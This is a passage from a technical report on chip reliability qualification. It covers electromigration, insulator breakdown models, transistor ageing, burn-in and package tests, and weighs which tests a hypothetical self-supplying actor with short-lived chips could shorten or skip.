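| 2 years | 128 °C | 5× | 2.2× |
| 1 year | 139 °C | 10× | 3.2× |

Lowering the lifetime target from ten years to one allows the wires to run about 34 °C hotter. The owner could instead keep the original temperature and current and accept a process whose wires fail ten times sooner, or one whose wire lifetimes vary more. With the typical patch life of 95 years, σ can be at most about 0.44 for a ten-year target and about 0.88 for a one-year target.

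The owner couldn't use all of this allowance. At ten times the current, the wires would generate a hundred times as much heat and lose ten times as much voltage. A chip at 139 °C would be hotter than chips are in the standard life test, and its transistors and insulators would age faster too.

Using up the allowance also removes the protection against assuming the wrong curve. If the owner of the example chip ran it 34 °C hotter, the 1% point would fall to two years on the lognormal curve, which still looks safe for a one-year life, but to three months on the Weibull curve. It would be safer to use only part of the allowance for extra heat or current and keep the rest as a margin.

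### Voids that form without current

Stress migration opens voids even in wires that carry no current. Copper shrinks more than the insulator around it as the wafer cools after manufacturing, which leaves the metal under tension. Its atoms later move to relieve the tension, leaving voids. Kioxia says that in copper the voids tend to form near vias.

Heat speeds up the atoms' movement, but it also relaxes the tension, because the metal gets closer to the temperature at which it formed. The damage is fastest at an intermediate temperature, which JEITA gives as 150 to 200 °C. Engineers test for this by baking wires one to ten metres long and chains of vias. JEITA recommends counting a 10 to 30% rise in resistance as failure.

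Engineers can't speed up the stress migration test by heating samples beyond the temperature at which stress migration is fastest, so they often bake the samples for a fixed time and check that none have failed. Intel did this for 1,000 hours. In the ruthenium experiments, the vias had no voids after more than 1,200 hours. If the chips have a shorter intended life, both this bake and the operating life test can be shorter. But chips run at 139 °C to use up the electromigration allowance would already be close to the temperature at which stress migration is fastest. The bake would then hardly speed up stress migration and would have to last almost as long as the chips' intended life.

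### Setting design rules without the tests

Chip designers need to know the maximum current density for each type of wire before they can finish a layout. Engineers calculate the *t*₅₀ needed to keep failures tolerable over the required life, then use Black's equation to find the current density that gives it. An actor that skipped the electromigration tests would have no measured values of *A* or σ for its own wires, and so no basis for these limits.

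Using published values would not help much. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives copper an activation energy of 0.8 to 1.2 eV. The two ends of that range give lifetimes that differ by a factor of more than 100 when extrapolated from 350 °C to 105 °C. Lifetime also depends on how well the factory runs. Kioxia mentions cases in which poorly optimised manufacturing significantly reduced the reliability of copper wires, because copper oxidises easily.

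Designers without data could also strengthen the wrong parts of the circuit. Yi and colleagues found no clear difference in lifetime between grids with one via at each circuit cell and grids with seven, but narrower rails with fewer vias between them cut lifetime by two thirds. Even a maker that runs tests can miss weak spots if it tests only single straight wires. Sapatnekar describes two-segment wires in which the segment carrying less current fails first because stress from its neighbour accumulates there.

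The operating life test would probably not catch a mistake in these limits. For wires that run at 105 °C in service, 1,000 hours at 125 °C and the same current is equivalent to only about five and a half months of electromigration, assuming an activation energy of 0.9 eV, so wiring that wore out after a year would pass. The actor could skip the electromigration tests by setting very low current limits and using wider wires, but the wider wires would take up space on every chip, while the tests would occupy the ovens for a week or two once the first wafers with test wires were ready.

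## Dielectric breakdown and transistor ageing tests

Chips also wear out in their insulators and transistors, at a rate that depends largely on the supply voltage. A self-supplying actor can slow this wear by running its chips at a lower voltage, though they will run somewhat slower. It needs test results to know how much to lower the voltage. Most of the tests take between a few hours and a few weeks. A few take more than a year, and the actor could skip those if its chips only needed to last a short time.

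### How an insulator breaks down

A transistor's gate is the electrode that turns its current on and off. An insulating film a few nanometres thick separates the gate from the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. Electrons can tunnel through a film this thin, and some damage it on the way. In time-dependent dielectric breakdown (TDDB), defects accumulate until enough of them line up to form a conducting path through the film. Stathis, in *Physical Models of Ultra Thin Oxide Reliability in CMOS Devices*, calls this build-up the widely accepted explanation and says that defects form at a rate that depends strongly on voltage.

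Babu and colleagues describe two stages of film failure. In a soft breakdown, the first path opens and leaks a little current. In a hard breakdown, the leakage heats the path, creates more defects and finally destroys the film.

The insulator between neighbouring wires can break down too. Chipmakers use materials with a low dielectric constant there because they let signals travel faster through the wires, but these materials insulate less well than silicon dioxide. According to Wong (2012), in *Time Dependent Dielectric Breakdown in Copper Low-k Interconnects*, the electric field in them can approach a million volts per centimetre. In several theories, copper ions also contribute to the damage by leaving the positive wire, drifting through the insulator and helping to open a conducting path.

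### From a small capacitor to a whole chip

Engineers test the gate insulator on small capacitors made with the same film. They hold many of them at a constant raised voltage, usually hot, and record when the leakage current through each one jumps. They repeat this at several voltages and fit a Weibull distribution to the failure times:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t* / *t*₆₃)^*m*]

*F* is the share of samples that have failed by time *t*, and *t*₆₃ is the time by which 63% have failed. As with the bathtub curve, *m* describes the spread. The smaller *m* is, the earlier the weakest samples fail compared with the typical one.

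As with the patches of wiring, one breakdown anywhere may be enough to make a chip fail. If the chip has *N* times as much insulator as a test capacitor, its *t*₆₃ is shorter by a factor of *N*^(1/*m*). *A Review of Reliability in Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Devices* (Wang, 2024) reports that this rule holds for gate-all-around transistors, with *m* between 1.1 and 1.8 for the gate insulator. In these transistors, the gate wraps around thin sheets of silicon. Chipmakers are adopting them in place of FinFETs, whose gate covers three sides of an upright fin.

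Suppose engineers test capacitors of 100 square micrometres at the temperature of normal use, and 63% fail within an hour at 1.5 V and within 500 hours, or about three weeks, at 1.3 V. Suppose also that *m* is 1.3 and that a large processor has 100 square millimetres of gate insulator, a million times as much as one capacitor. The chip's *t*₆₃ is then about 41,000 times shorter than the capacitor's. If the owner will accept only 1% of chips failing, the usable life is another 34 times shorter. Together, these effects shorten the life by a factor of 1.4 million, so at 1.3 V, 1% of chips would fail in just over a second.

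These figures depend heavily on *m*. If *m* were 1.1 instead of 1.3, the chips would last a thirteenth as long. Engineers need a large sample of capacitors to tell the two values apart.

### Four ways to extrapolate

The processor will run at about 0.75 V, where a capacitor would last too long for engineers to test it to failure. They have to extrapolate from the stress tests instead. There are several competing formulas for the gate insulator, and Kioxia says that "none has been established as authoritative". The table applies four of them to the example. They are named for the electric field *E* but written here in terms of the voltage *V*, because the two are proportional in a film of fixed thickness. Each formula has one constant (γ, α, *n* or *G*) that sets how steeply life depends on voltage, and it can be calculated from the two test results.

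| Model | Life is proportional to | Time until 1% of chips fail at 0.75 V |
|---|---|---|
| E | exp(−γ*V*) | 1 year |
| Root-E | exp(−α√*V*) | 23 years |
| Power law | *V*^(−*n*) | 950 years |
| 1/E | exp(*G*/*V*) | 28 million years |

All four curves pass through both test results. They differ only in how they bend below 1.3 V, and their predictions are still close at slightly lower test voltages. At 1.2 V, the predicted time for 63% of the capacitors to fail is 1.3 years under the E model, 1.5 under root-E, 1.8 under the power law and 2.8 under 1/E, so engineers would have to wait more than a year to choose between them.

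Larger capacitors could shorten the wait. A one-square-millimetre capacitor would fail about 1,200 times sooner than the small ones, so engineers could test it at 1.1 V, where the E model predicts a *t*₆₃ of nine days and the power law predicts 25 days. But a large capacitor leaks a lot of current even before it breaks down. *Gate Oxide Reliability for Nano-Scale CMOS* (Stathis, 2006) warns that this leakage can hide a soft breakdown in a large or very thin sample.

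Each model is based on a proposed physical mechanism. In the E model, developed by Joe McPherson and colleagues, the field itself stretches and breaks weak bonds. In the 1/E model, electrons that cross the film release positive charges on the far side, which get trapped in the film and strengthen the field. Babu and colleagues link the power law to electrons shaking hydrogen atoms loose at the film's edge, and say engineers often use it for films thinner than 4 nanometres. Root-E is mainly a model for the insulator between wires and is based on copper drift.

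For modern gates, the evidence favours the power law. *On voltage acceleration models of time to breakdown* (Wu and Suñé, 2009) compared the E, 1/E and power-law models using three independent methods. The power law fitted best when electrons tunnel across the whole film, as they do in thin gates below 1 V, while 1/E fitted best at voltages high enough for electrons to tunnel through only part of the film's energy barrier. Stathis shows that forecasts of the highest safe voltage rose between 1998 and 2002 as laboratories collected more data, and that the most optimistic of them used the power law.

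Researchers have run long tests on the insulator between wires. Croes, Roussel and colleagues (2013), in *Low field TDDB of BEOL interconnects using >40 months of data*, found that the power law and a more complicated model based on damage by fast electrons performed better than all the other proposed models and agreed closely with each other. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Opportunities for further BEOL technology scaling using power-law IMD TDDB model*, ran tests of up to eight months on 14- and 10-nanometre processes and concluded that the root-E model was too conservative. Wong had earlier found that the E model tends to predict the shortest lifetimes of all.

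Croes and colleagues also found an exception in their most porous material, which responded differently to voltage at high and low fields, probably because it broke down in a different way. No formula fitted to quick tests would have predicted its life, and an actor that adopted a new porous insulator could not assume that its own would be more predictable.

If the insulator is well understood, most of the dispute over the models does not matter for chips with a short intended life, as with the two curves in the wiring example. An owner that needed its chips for one year could accept the process whichever of the four models was right, while a seller promising ten years would need the long tests to show that the E model was wrong.

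Breakdown may also be less harmful than the calculation assumes. Stathis argues that a chip fails only when the leakage grows large enough to disrupt a circuit, which can lengthen lifetime estimates by several orders of magnitude. In his simulations of a 130-nanometre process, the logic gates after a damaged one restored the signal as long as it stayed on the correct side of the switching point. Memory cells were more fragile, and a leak of 20 to 50 microamperes in the worst place halved a cell's noise margin. The insulating films in that work were older and simpler than today's, so an actor would have to repeat it before relying on the longer estimates.

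### Transistors that slow down

Transistors also age without breaking. In bias temperature instability (BTI), voltage on the gate traps charges in and around the insulator, which raises the threshold voltage needed to turn the transistor on. The transistor then carries less current and switches more slowly. When the gate voltage is off, some of the charges escape and the transistor partly recovers. By Babu and colleagues' formula, the threshold voltage of a transistor that is on half the time shifts about 78% as much as that of one that is always on. Because recovery starts at once, engineers have to measure the shift within milliseconds of removing the stress.

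This ageing slows over time. In Wang's values for p-type transistors, which a negative gate voltage turns on, the shift grows roughly as the fourth root of time and as the voltage to the power 5.5. Ten years of use therefore produces only 1.8 times the shift of one year. By the same values, 1,000 seconds at 1.2 V does about as much damage as a year at 0.75 V and the same temperature. The test takes an afternoon, so skipping it would save almost nothing.

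Hot-carrier damage occurs when the field along the channel speeds up some of the current's electrons so much that they enter the insulator near the transistor's output end or break bonds there. Babu and colleagues describe the damage as permanent. It is worst in n-type transistors, whose current consists of electrons. According to *An Overview of Hot Carrier Degradation on Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Transistors* (2025), the problem is growing because chipmakers have shortened transistors faster than they have lowered the voltage, which has strengthened the field.

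A slower transistor still works if the clock is slow enough. A common approximation makes the top clock speed proportional to (*V* − *V*ₜ)^1.3 / *V*, where *V* is the supply voltage and *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage. With a supply of 0.75 V and a threshold of 0.3 V, a circuit would lose about 9% of its speed if ten years of use raised the threshold by 30 millivolts. After one year the shift would be 17 millivolts and the loss 5%, so an owner that needed the chip for only a year could set the clock about 4% faster from the start. The owner could also measure each chip in service and slow it down only as it aged, whereas a seller has to promise one speed for the chip's whole life.

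The other remedy is to raise the voltage. Adding 30 millivolts would recover more than half of the lost speed, but the insulator would last only a fifth as long if its life follows a power law in voltage with an exponent of 40. Extra voltage can also speed up the ageing, as happened in some Intel desktop processors.

### Results for gate-all-around transistors

An actor building a new factory would probably want gate-all-around transistors, and published results for them are mostly reassuring. Wang reports that Samsung found BTI in p-type transistors was about 20% better in its 3-nanometre version than in its earlier FinFETs, and the gate insulator was equally robust. In *Channel Material and Inner Spacer Impact on Gate Stack TDDB*, IBM researchers also found robust insulators in every variant they tried, though the margin was narrower in p-type transistors.

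Hot-carrier tests on these transistors need a correction for self-heating. Insulating layers surround the silicon sheets and trap heat, so a transistor under constant stress runs hotter than one that switches briefly in normal use. Before correction, Samsung's p-type transistors looked worse than the 4-nanometre FinFETs. After correction, they were comparable, and the n-type ones were slightly better. IBM's *Hot Carrier Degradation and Performance Boost on Si Channel NFET* also reports robust end-of-life results after correction for self-heating. An actor that left out the correction could reject a sound process or give up speed unnecessarily.

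The weak point is the inner spacer, a small insulating wall between the gate and the transistor's current terminals that FinFETs don't have. Factories find its thickness and shape hard to control. Wang calculates that near operating voltage it is more likely to fail than the gate insulator, especially if the owner tolerates few failures. Its *m* can be as low as 0.57. At that value, a chip with a million times as much spacer as the test structure has a life about 34 billion times shorter, compared with 41,000 times shorter in the gate example.

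Measuring the spacer takes a special structure, because in an ordinary transistor the gate insulator may fail first. One IBM team fully oxidised the silicon sheets so that only the spacer could break. From those tests, the team projected a maximum voltage of 1.3 V at 125 °C for 2,500 metres of spacer and a failure rate of 100 per million. That is far above 0.75 V, but the result applies to IBM's spacer, and a new factory would have to find out how uniform its own was.

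Some older methods for checking the insulator are also hard to use on such small transistors. *Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets* (2026) instead measures the slow random flicker in a transistor's current, caused largely by the same defects as BTI. This doesn't damage the transistor, so engineers can repeat the measurement on many devices across a wafer.

### What a lower voltage buys

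Lowering the operating voltage makes insulators last far longer. In Wang's tables, the power-law exponent relating lifetime to voltage is between 44 and 62 for the gate insulator and 31 or 32 for the inner spacer at 125 °C. At an exponent of 40, cutting the voltage by 5.6% makes the insulator last ten times as long.

The next table starts from 0.75 V and uses an exponent of 32 for the spacer and 44 for the gate insulator. The speed and power figures come from the clock formula above, and the power figures include only switching power.

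| Voltage cut | Spacer life | Gate insulator life | Speed lost | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5× | 10× | 6% | 15% |
| 10% | 29× | 100× | 12% | 29% |
| 20% | 1,300× | 18,000× | 26% | 53% |

The speed lost by lowering the voltage varies between processes. Microchip's published settings cut the clock speed by 20% for an 8% drop in voltage, a larger loss than the formula gives. The voltage also can't go below the minimum that memory cells need to hold their data reliably, and BTI raises that minimum as the chip ages.

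After a 5% voltage cut, an owner short of chips would need about 6% more of them to do the same work. An owner short of electricity may get more work done, since each operation takes about 10% less energy and the same power supply can run more chips. Lower voltage also slows BTI and hot-carrier damage, and it reduces electromigration because the wires carry less current and run cooler.

### Whether derating can replace the tests

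Derating, or running the chips at a lower voltage, can replace the year-long tests that separate the four models. In the worked example, the E model predicts that the chips will last one year at 0.75 V. Lowering the supply by 0.02 V would extend that to two years and reduce speed by about 3%. A ten-year life would require lowering the voltage by nearly 10%, which would reduce speed by 12%. A seller that ships millions of chips has good reason to test for eight months or more to avoid such a loss, but an owner that plans to replace its chips after two years has very little reason to.

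The actor has less reason to skip the short tests, because the example's starting point came from them. Without them it would not know *m*, and the predicted life of the gate insulator changes by a factor of about 670 across Wang's range of 1.1 to 1.8. It also would not know about thin spots. Where the film is 20% thinner than intended, the field is 25% stronger, and at an exponent of 44 that spot would fail about 18,000 times sooner. A 20% cut in voltage would compensate exactly, but without measuring the film the actor would not know whether it needed to cut 20%, 5% or nothing. If it guessed high, it would lose a quarter of its computing until it found out, to skip a test that takes about three weeks.

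The actor could avoid the wait by starting its chips at 10% below the planned voltage while the capacitors were still under test. Three weeks at that voltage would wear the gate insulator about as much as five hours at full voltage, and the spacer about as much as 17 hours. The fleet would lose about two and a half days of computing because of the slower clock. The actor could then raise the voltage if the test results were good, or leave it at the lower level if they were bad.

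## Early-life screening and package tests

The wiring and insulator tests show when ordinary chips will wear out, but they rarely reveal the few chips with hidden defects. To find these, makers use burn-in and an early-life test on a large sample. They test the finished packages separately. An AI actor that made chips only for itself and could tolerate losing 1% of them early could skip the early-life test and most of the humidity tests. It would still have to test whether its packages withstand temperature swings, possibly for longer than the standard requires.

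### How many chips the early-life test needs

Engineers run the early-life test under the same conditions as HTOL, but for only 48 to 168 hours and on far more chips.

The sample sizes are calculated the same way as the 231 chips in HTOL, except that JEDEC asks for 60% confidence in this test instead of 90%. The sample therefore has to be large enough that a product exactly at the limit would pass only 40% of the time. That takes 916 chips for a limit of 1,000 failures per million (0.999^916 is 0.40) and 9,163 chips for a limit of 100 per million. If one chip fails, the maker needs 2,022 chips to show that the failure rate is within 1,000 per million.

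If 92 chips run without a failure, the actor can be 60% confident that the early-life failure rate is below 1%. The HTOL sample is more than twice as large, and engineers normally check it after 168 hours, so the actor could use that readout for this test.

The saving is considerable for the largest AI chips. Israni puts the price of one packaged module of processors and memory at $20,000 to $40,000, so 916 modules are worth $18 million to $37 million. At 1,200 watts each, they would draw 1.1 megawatts, and 9,163 modules would draw 11 megawatts. JEDEC counts the early-life test as non-destructive, so the maker can reuse the samples in other tests, but it still has to build, power and cool them.

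If a module contains many chips, a 1% limit on module failures requires a much lower failure rate for each chip. A module with two processors and eight memory stacks, each made of 12 memory chips and one base chip, contains 106 chips. If any one of them can disable the module and all are equally likely to fail, each can have a failure rate of only about 94 per million.

The test must also cover the whole early-life period. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 48 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to five months of service at 55 °C but only 20 days at 85 °C. Extra voltage makes up the difference for many defects. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Easing the stress for package level burn in*, most defects develop at a rate proportional to the voltage raised to a power between 20 and 40. Testing at 10% above the normal voltage would make them develop 7 to 45 times faster, so the test would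 cover at least four months at 85 °C instead of 20 days. Extra voltage would not help find voids in the wiring.

JEDEC's *Early Life Failure Rate Calculation Procedure for Semiconductor Components* (2007) lists several uses for the calculated failure rate, including meeting customers' requirements, estimating service costs and giving feedback to the production line. The actor would still need the service estimates and production feedback to know how many spares to build and whether its factory was improving.

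### What burn-in costs for a kilowatt chip

Burn-in uses similar stresses, but makers apply it to every chip and then put the survivors into service. Semiconductor Engineering says that it usually lasts 24 to 48 hours for packaged chips, and that most AI modules go through it while consumer chips rarely do. If few chips fail in the first three months or so, some customers burn in only 10 or 20% of production.

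Burning in a $30,000 module at 1,200 watts for 48 hours would use about $6 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The delay would cost about $80, the value of two days of a two-year life. A factory making 100,000 modules a year would need about 550 burn-in positions running continuously, each with its own cooling and a socket that can press thousands of pins into contact. Burn-in can also damage good chips through overheating, static discharge or excess voltage.

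If 1% of modules are weak, finding each one in package-level burn-in costs about $8,600 in electricity and lost time, before the cost of the equipment. Israni says that a failure in package-level burn-in generally means scrapping the whole module, as a failure in the field does, so the actor gains only by avoiding the disruption of a failure in the server. If each module costs $30,000, spread over two years, stopping 10,000 modules for half an hour also costs about $8,600. Burn-in would therefore be worth its cost for chips going into one large training run, where a single failure can stop all the others, but probably not for chips that answer separate requests.

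Without burn-in, weak chips fail over a longer period. A server running at 85 °C, with the voltage 10% lower than in burn-in, would take between four months and more than two years to put the same stress on voltage-sensitive defects as a 48-hour burn-in. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 modules were weak and those 1,000 modules failed over four months, about eight would fail each day. Some chips might also return wrong answers before they stopped working.

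The actor could avoid scrapping whole modules by stressing the chips on the wafer, before packaging. An executive at Aehr Test Systems told Semiconductor Engineering that finding a fault after packaging can cost 10 to 100 times as much as finding it before. Aehr sells wafer-level burn-in equipment, so it benefits from this claim, but the claim is plausible because the modules are expensive.

Wafer-level burn-in runs into the same power limit as life tests on the wafer. In an example from Israni, a wafer holds 80 processors that each draw 350 watts during a two-hour burn-in. Engineers must stress them ten at a time, so the wafer takes 16 hours, which is still only 12 minutes of machine time per chip. They could stress 40 chips at a time by activating a quarter of each chip's cores, but the wafer would still take 16 hours if every core needs two hours of activity.

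NXP, which makes chips for cars, has moved much of its screening to the wafer. It applies high voltage to find weak insulation and bakes the wafers to find voids. Wafers can take 200 to 300 °C, compared with 150 to 175 °C for packaged chips. Software then flags suspicious chips, such as those near the wafer's edge or with unusual measurements, and NXP puts only these through package-level burn-in. NXP needed several years and a lot of data to convince its customers. The actor would need similar data to know that the method worked on its own defects. Wafer-level stress also can't test solder joints that the factory has not yet made, which is one reason many chipmakers still burn in the finished package.

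### Damp, storage and static

JEDEC requires each of the longer package tests to be run on 75 chips, 25 from each of three lots. The table gives each test's standard length and what an actor could do if its chips stayed in its own liquid-cooled halls for two years. The length given for the temperature cycling test is based on two cycles an hour.

| Test | Standard length | For the actor's own halls |
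|---|---|---|
| Damp heat, 85 °C and 85% humidity | 1,000 hours | Drop |
| Faster damp heat, 110 °C and 85% humidity | 264 hours | Run once for a new assembly line |
| High-temperature storage, 150 °C | 1,000 hours | Shorten to 200–540 hours |
| Temperature cycling, 0 to 100 °C | 2,300 cycles (48 days) | Set by the measured load swings |
| Electrostatic discharge | Short, 3 chips per method | Keep |
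| Latch-up | Short, 3 chips | Keep |

Before the damp and temperature cycling tests, engineers put the samples through preconditioning, which imitates the heat of soldering a chip to a circuit board. It usually starts by soaking the package in moist air, because plastic absorbs water in storage, and that water can turn to steam during soldering and crack the package. An actor that soldered its chips soon after packaging them, or kept them in sealed dry bags, could drop the soak but would still need the heating step.

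The damp heat test accelerates corrosion and the movement of metal ions between conductors. Engineers keep the chip's power as low as possible, because a hot chip dries itself out. The slower version takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 85 °C. The faster version takes 96 hours at 130 °C for packages with metal leads and 264 hours at 110 °C for packages that sit on solder balls. At an activation energy of 0.7 eV, each of the faster tests does slightly more damage than the slower one, so a maker with suitable equipment doesn't need the slower one.

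A data centre is much drier than either test. If damage is proportional to the cube of the relative humidity, a common assumption, a chip that sat switched off at 25 °C and 50% humidity would take about 50 years to accumulate the damage done by the 1,000-hour test. A running chip would take far longer. In a liquid-cooled hall, liquid water from a coolant leak or condensation is a bigger danger, but the test doesn't reproduce it. At 25 °C and 50% humidity, keeping the coolant above about 14 °C would prevent condensation. The faster version could still be worth running once for a new assembly line, since it might expose contamination or poor sealing.

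In the high-temperature storage test, chips sit unpowered in an oven. JEDEC uses it to find slow chemical changes, such as the growth of brittle compounds where solder meets copper. Despite the test's name, these changes also happen in working chips that run hot, so they would still affect the actor's chips. The actor could shorten the test to match its chips' life. Assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, two years at 85 °C correspond to about 540 hours at 150 °C, and two years at 70 °C to about 200 hours.

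The electrostatic discharge tests imitate a shock from a person's hand and from a chip that has built up charge itself. A factory without human handlers would reduce the first risk, but machines can still charge a chip and then touch it to metal. The tests use three chips each and take little time, so an actor with good control of static might instead save by making the protective circuits at each pin smaller. Latch-up can happen in service when the supply voltage spikes. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test* quotes an IBM engineer who says that starting and stopping AI workloads can cause large power swings and failures in operation. That makes latch-up more relevant in an AI data centre, even if the actor is the only user.

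### Temperature swings

A package contains silicon, copper, solder and plastic, which expand by different amounts when heated. Repeated temperature swings bend the package and strain its solder joints until some crack. JEDEC uses the Coffin-Manson relation to estimate how many swings a joint will survive. That number is proportional to 1/Δ*T*², where Δ*T* is the size of the swing. JEDEC chose the exponent 2 for solder because it gives the most cautious conversion from test swings to swings in use. Other kinds of damage have higher exponents, so the large swings in the test speed them up even more.

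Liquid cooling keeps the coolant temperature steady, but the chip still heats and cools with its workload. A chip that runs 40 °C hotter than its coolant at full load cools by nearly 40 °C when the work stops. The next table shows how many test cycles from 0 to 100 °C match two years of such swings, and how long the test takes at two cycles an hour.

| Swing in service | One a day | One an hour | One every ten minutes |
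|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 120 cycles (2.4 days) | 2,800 cycles (58 days) | 17,000 cycles (350 days) |
| 20 °C | 29 cycles (15 hours) | 700 cycles (15 days) | 4,200 cycles (88 days) |
| 10 °C | 7 cycles (4 hours) | 175 cycles (4 days) | 1,050 cycles (22 days) |

The standard 2,300 cycles are far more than the server in JEDEC's example needs, but too few for a chip whose temperature swings by 40 °C every hour. The actor could reduce the problem by scheduling its work to keep the load steady, or by changing the power gradually. Halving the swing would quadruple the life of the solder joints and cut the test to a quarter of its length. The formula leaves out the peak temperature and how long the solder stays hot, so these figures are rough.

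The actor could also drop the coldest versions of the test. JEDEC's options include cycling from −40, −55 or −65 °C. It advises that these may not suit chips that never get below freezing or chips soldered face down on plastic-based substrates, and large AI processors usually fit both descriptions.

### Large packages

Large modules make solder fatigue worse. Semiconductor Engineering says they are now about 100 mm on a side and expects 150 mm soon. In a simple model, the strain on a corner joint is proportional to its distance from the centre. Going from 100 to 150 mm would then raise the strain by half and shorten the joint's life to 44% of what it was. Warping also makes it harder to solder the package flat, so some joints may be weak from the start.

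An oven heats the whole package evenly, whereas a working module has hot processors beside cooler memory. JEDEC used to require power temperature cycling, in which engineers switch the chip on and off while its surroundings heat and cool, but dropped the requirement when it rewrote its standard in the 2000s. An actor with kilowatt modules would have good reason to bring the test back, because it better matches what happens when a training job stops and starts.

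JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of and Failure Mechanisms Associated with Assembled Solid State Surface-Mount* (2023) warns that soldering a package to a board can change the stresses inside it, so a failure may appear in a different place or at a different time than in a loose part. JEDEC recommends testing the assembled part but doesn't always require it. A seller may not know which board or cooling plate its customers will use, but the actor knows both and could run the whole test on its own server boards, with the cooling plate pressing on the package as it would in service.

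### Qualifying the memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on a base chip, can account for more than half the cost of an AI package, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Testers lose direct access to many of its connections once it sits beside the processor. The memory maker tests the stacks before shipping them, but if a connection turns out to be bad after assembly, it may be unclear who is at fault. An actor that made both parts would avoid disputes over fault and could build in whatever test circuits it wanted, but it would still have to find the bad connections.

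Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, runs its own qualification tests on the memory it buys, and the time this takes varies widely. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months*, Samsung finished developing its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024 but passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025, after repeated failures. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025) describes a third failed attempt in June 2025. The bare chips had reportedly passed a month earlier, but the full package still had to be tested. TrendForce later reported that Samsung eventually reworked the memory chip itself. Samsung's competitor SK hynix had been mass-producing 12-layer HBM3E since September 2024.

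Qualification went faster for the next generations. SK hynix announced in September 2025 that it had finished developing HBM4. By early June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had all qualified, according to Nyheter24's *Nvidia väljer leverantörer för ny AI-plattform* (2026). SK hynix began volume shipments to Nvidia at the end of that month, nine months after finishing development, according to Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (2026). Samsung started shipping samples of the next version, HBM4E, in May 2026, and Nvidia finished testing it about four months later, in late September. The September date comes from Korean press coverage cited in HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026), and Samsung had not confirmed it.

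During these months, a buyer checks the memory's speed, power use and fit with its processor as well as its reliability. Buyers' standards also differed, and Samsung was already supplying HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom while it was failing Nvidia's tests. An actor that made its own memory could likewise accept stacks that ran slower or hotter than planned and adjust its processors to suit. It would have much less room to accept weak joints between the layers, because one failed stack could make the whole module unusable.

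## How many months the tests hold up production

A full round of the standard tests takes about two months, including 1,000 hours of stress and time for preparation and measurement, because engineers run the tests side by side on separate samples. Running them one after another would take about eight months, and the year-long insulator tests would add to that. The two-month round often doesn't delay production, because the maker can start making chips in volume before the results are in. The delay is much longer when a test fails and the factory has to change its process and make new wafers.

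Published durations are longer than two months because they include the wait for samples. Weebit Nano, which develops a type of memory called ReRAM, says its full qualification takes three to six months. It tests several lots one after another, and the factory has to make each lot separately. Weebit runs a shorter initial qualification first so that customers can start designing products around the memory while the longer tests continue.

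### When each test can start

Many of the tests don't need a finished chip, so engineers can start them long before the first one exists.

| Tests | Samples | Earliest start | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromigration and stress migration | Wafers with test wires | During process development | Current limits for chip designers |
| Insulator breakdown and transistor ageing | Wafers with test capacitors and transistors | During process development | Supply voltage and clock speed |
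| Temperature cycling and humidity | Packages, at first with dummy chips inside | Before the first working chips | Package materials and cooling |
| Static discharge and latch-up | A few finished chips | When samples arrive | Whether the design needs a fix |
| Operating life and early life | Finished, packaged chips | When samples arrive | Release for use |

Designers can start with provisional current limits, because laying out a chip takes much longer than the week or two of electromigration tests. The owner can set the supply voltage even later, after the chips are in their racks. The operating life test and the final round of package tests are therefore the most likely to hold up a release, because they need finished modules and take weeks.

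Engineers usually have other work to do on a new chip during those weeks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon. Most of the others presumably needed a corrected version, and engineers can stress the first version while the factory makes the second. If the wiring or the package wears out too soon, the fix can go into the second version without adding a round of manufacturing.

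A factory that changes its process may have to repeat earlier tests. If it changes how it deposits copper, it may have to measure the life of its wires again. Wang's essay on circuit design uses the term "revalidation locality" for how much earlier evidence a change invalidates, and a factory faces the same question each time it adjusts a step. JEDEC's rules specify in advance which tests to repeat after some changes, such as a new wiring metal. A self-supplying actor could decide case by case, for example by keeping its insulator results after a change that affected only the wiring. An AI system might do this well, since it requires tracking how thousands of process steps affect one another, but if it wrongly kept a result, the actor would be relying on a test of a process it no longer runs.

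### Making chips before the results are in

Foundries offer at-risk production on new processes, called "risk production", and the customer normally accepts that some wafers may be useless.

An advanced wafer spends longer in the factory than a sample spends in the test oven. If volume wafers start on the same day as the operating life test, the result comes back while the wafers are still unfinished. A pass then causes no delay. After a failure, the owner loses unfinished wafers, which are much cheaper than finished modules with memory attached.

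*Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes a timing fault in the memory of a chip for particle detectors at the physics laboratory CERN. When engineers began looking for a manufacturing fix, the factory had already finished 300 of the 700 planned wafers, and it was too late to change those. It had started another 200 that could still take a modified process, and the remaining 200 could use whatever process the engineers chose. The fault had nothing to do with ageing, but a failed reliability test would divide a production run in the same way.

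The foundry suggested shortening the transistors' gates by 2 or 4 nanometres, or using its own technique for speeding up transistors. The engineers tried the changes on experimental wafers and judged the 4-nanometre change the best compromise. The speed-up technique altered the chip's analogue circuits so much that the engineers doubted the wafers made with it would be usable. So even after finding a fault, a maker may have to test several repairs for side effects.

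A factory builds the transistors before the wiring, so it can still apply a wiring fix to wafers that are too far along for a transistor fix. An actor that started production before the tests finished could therefore pause some wafers after the transistor steps until the electromigration results arrived.

### A new design on a qualified process

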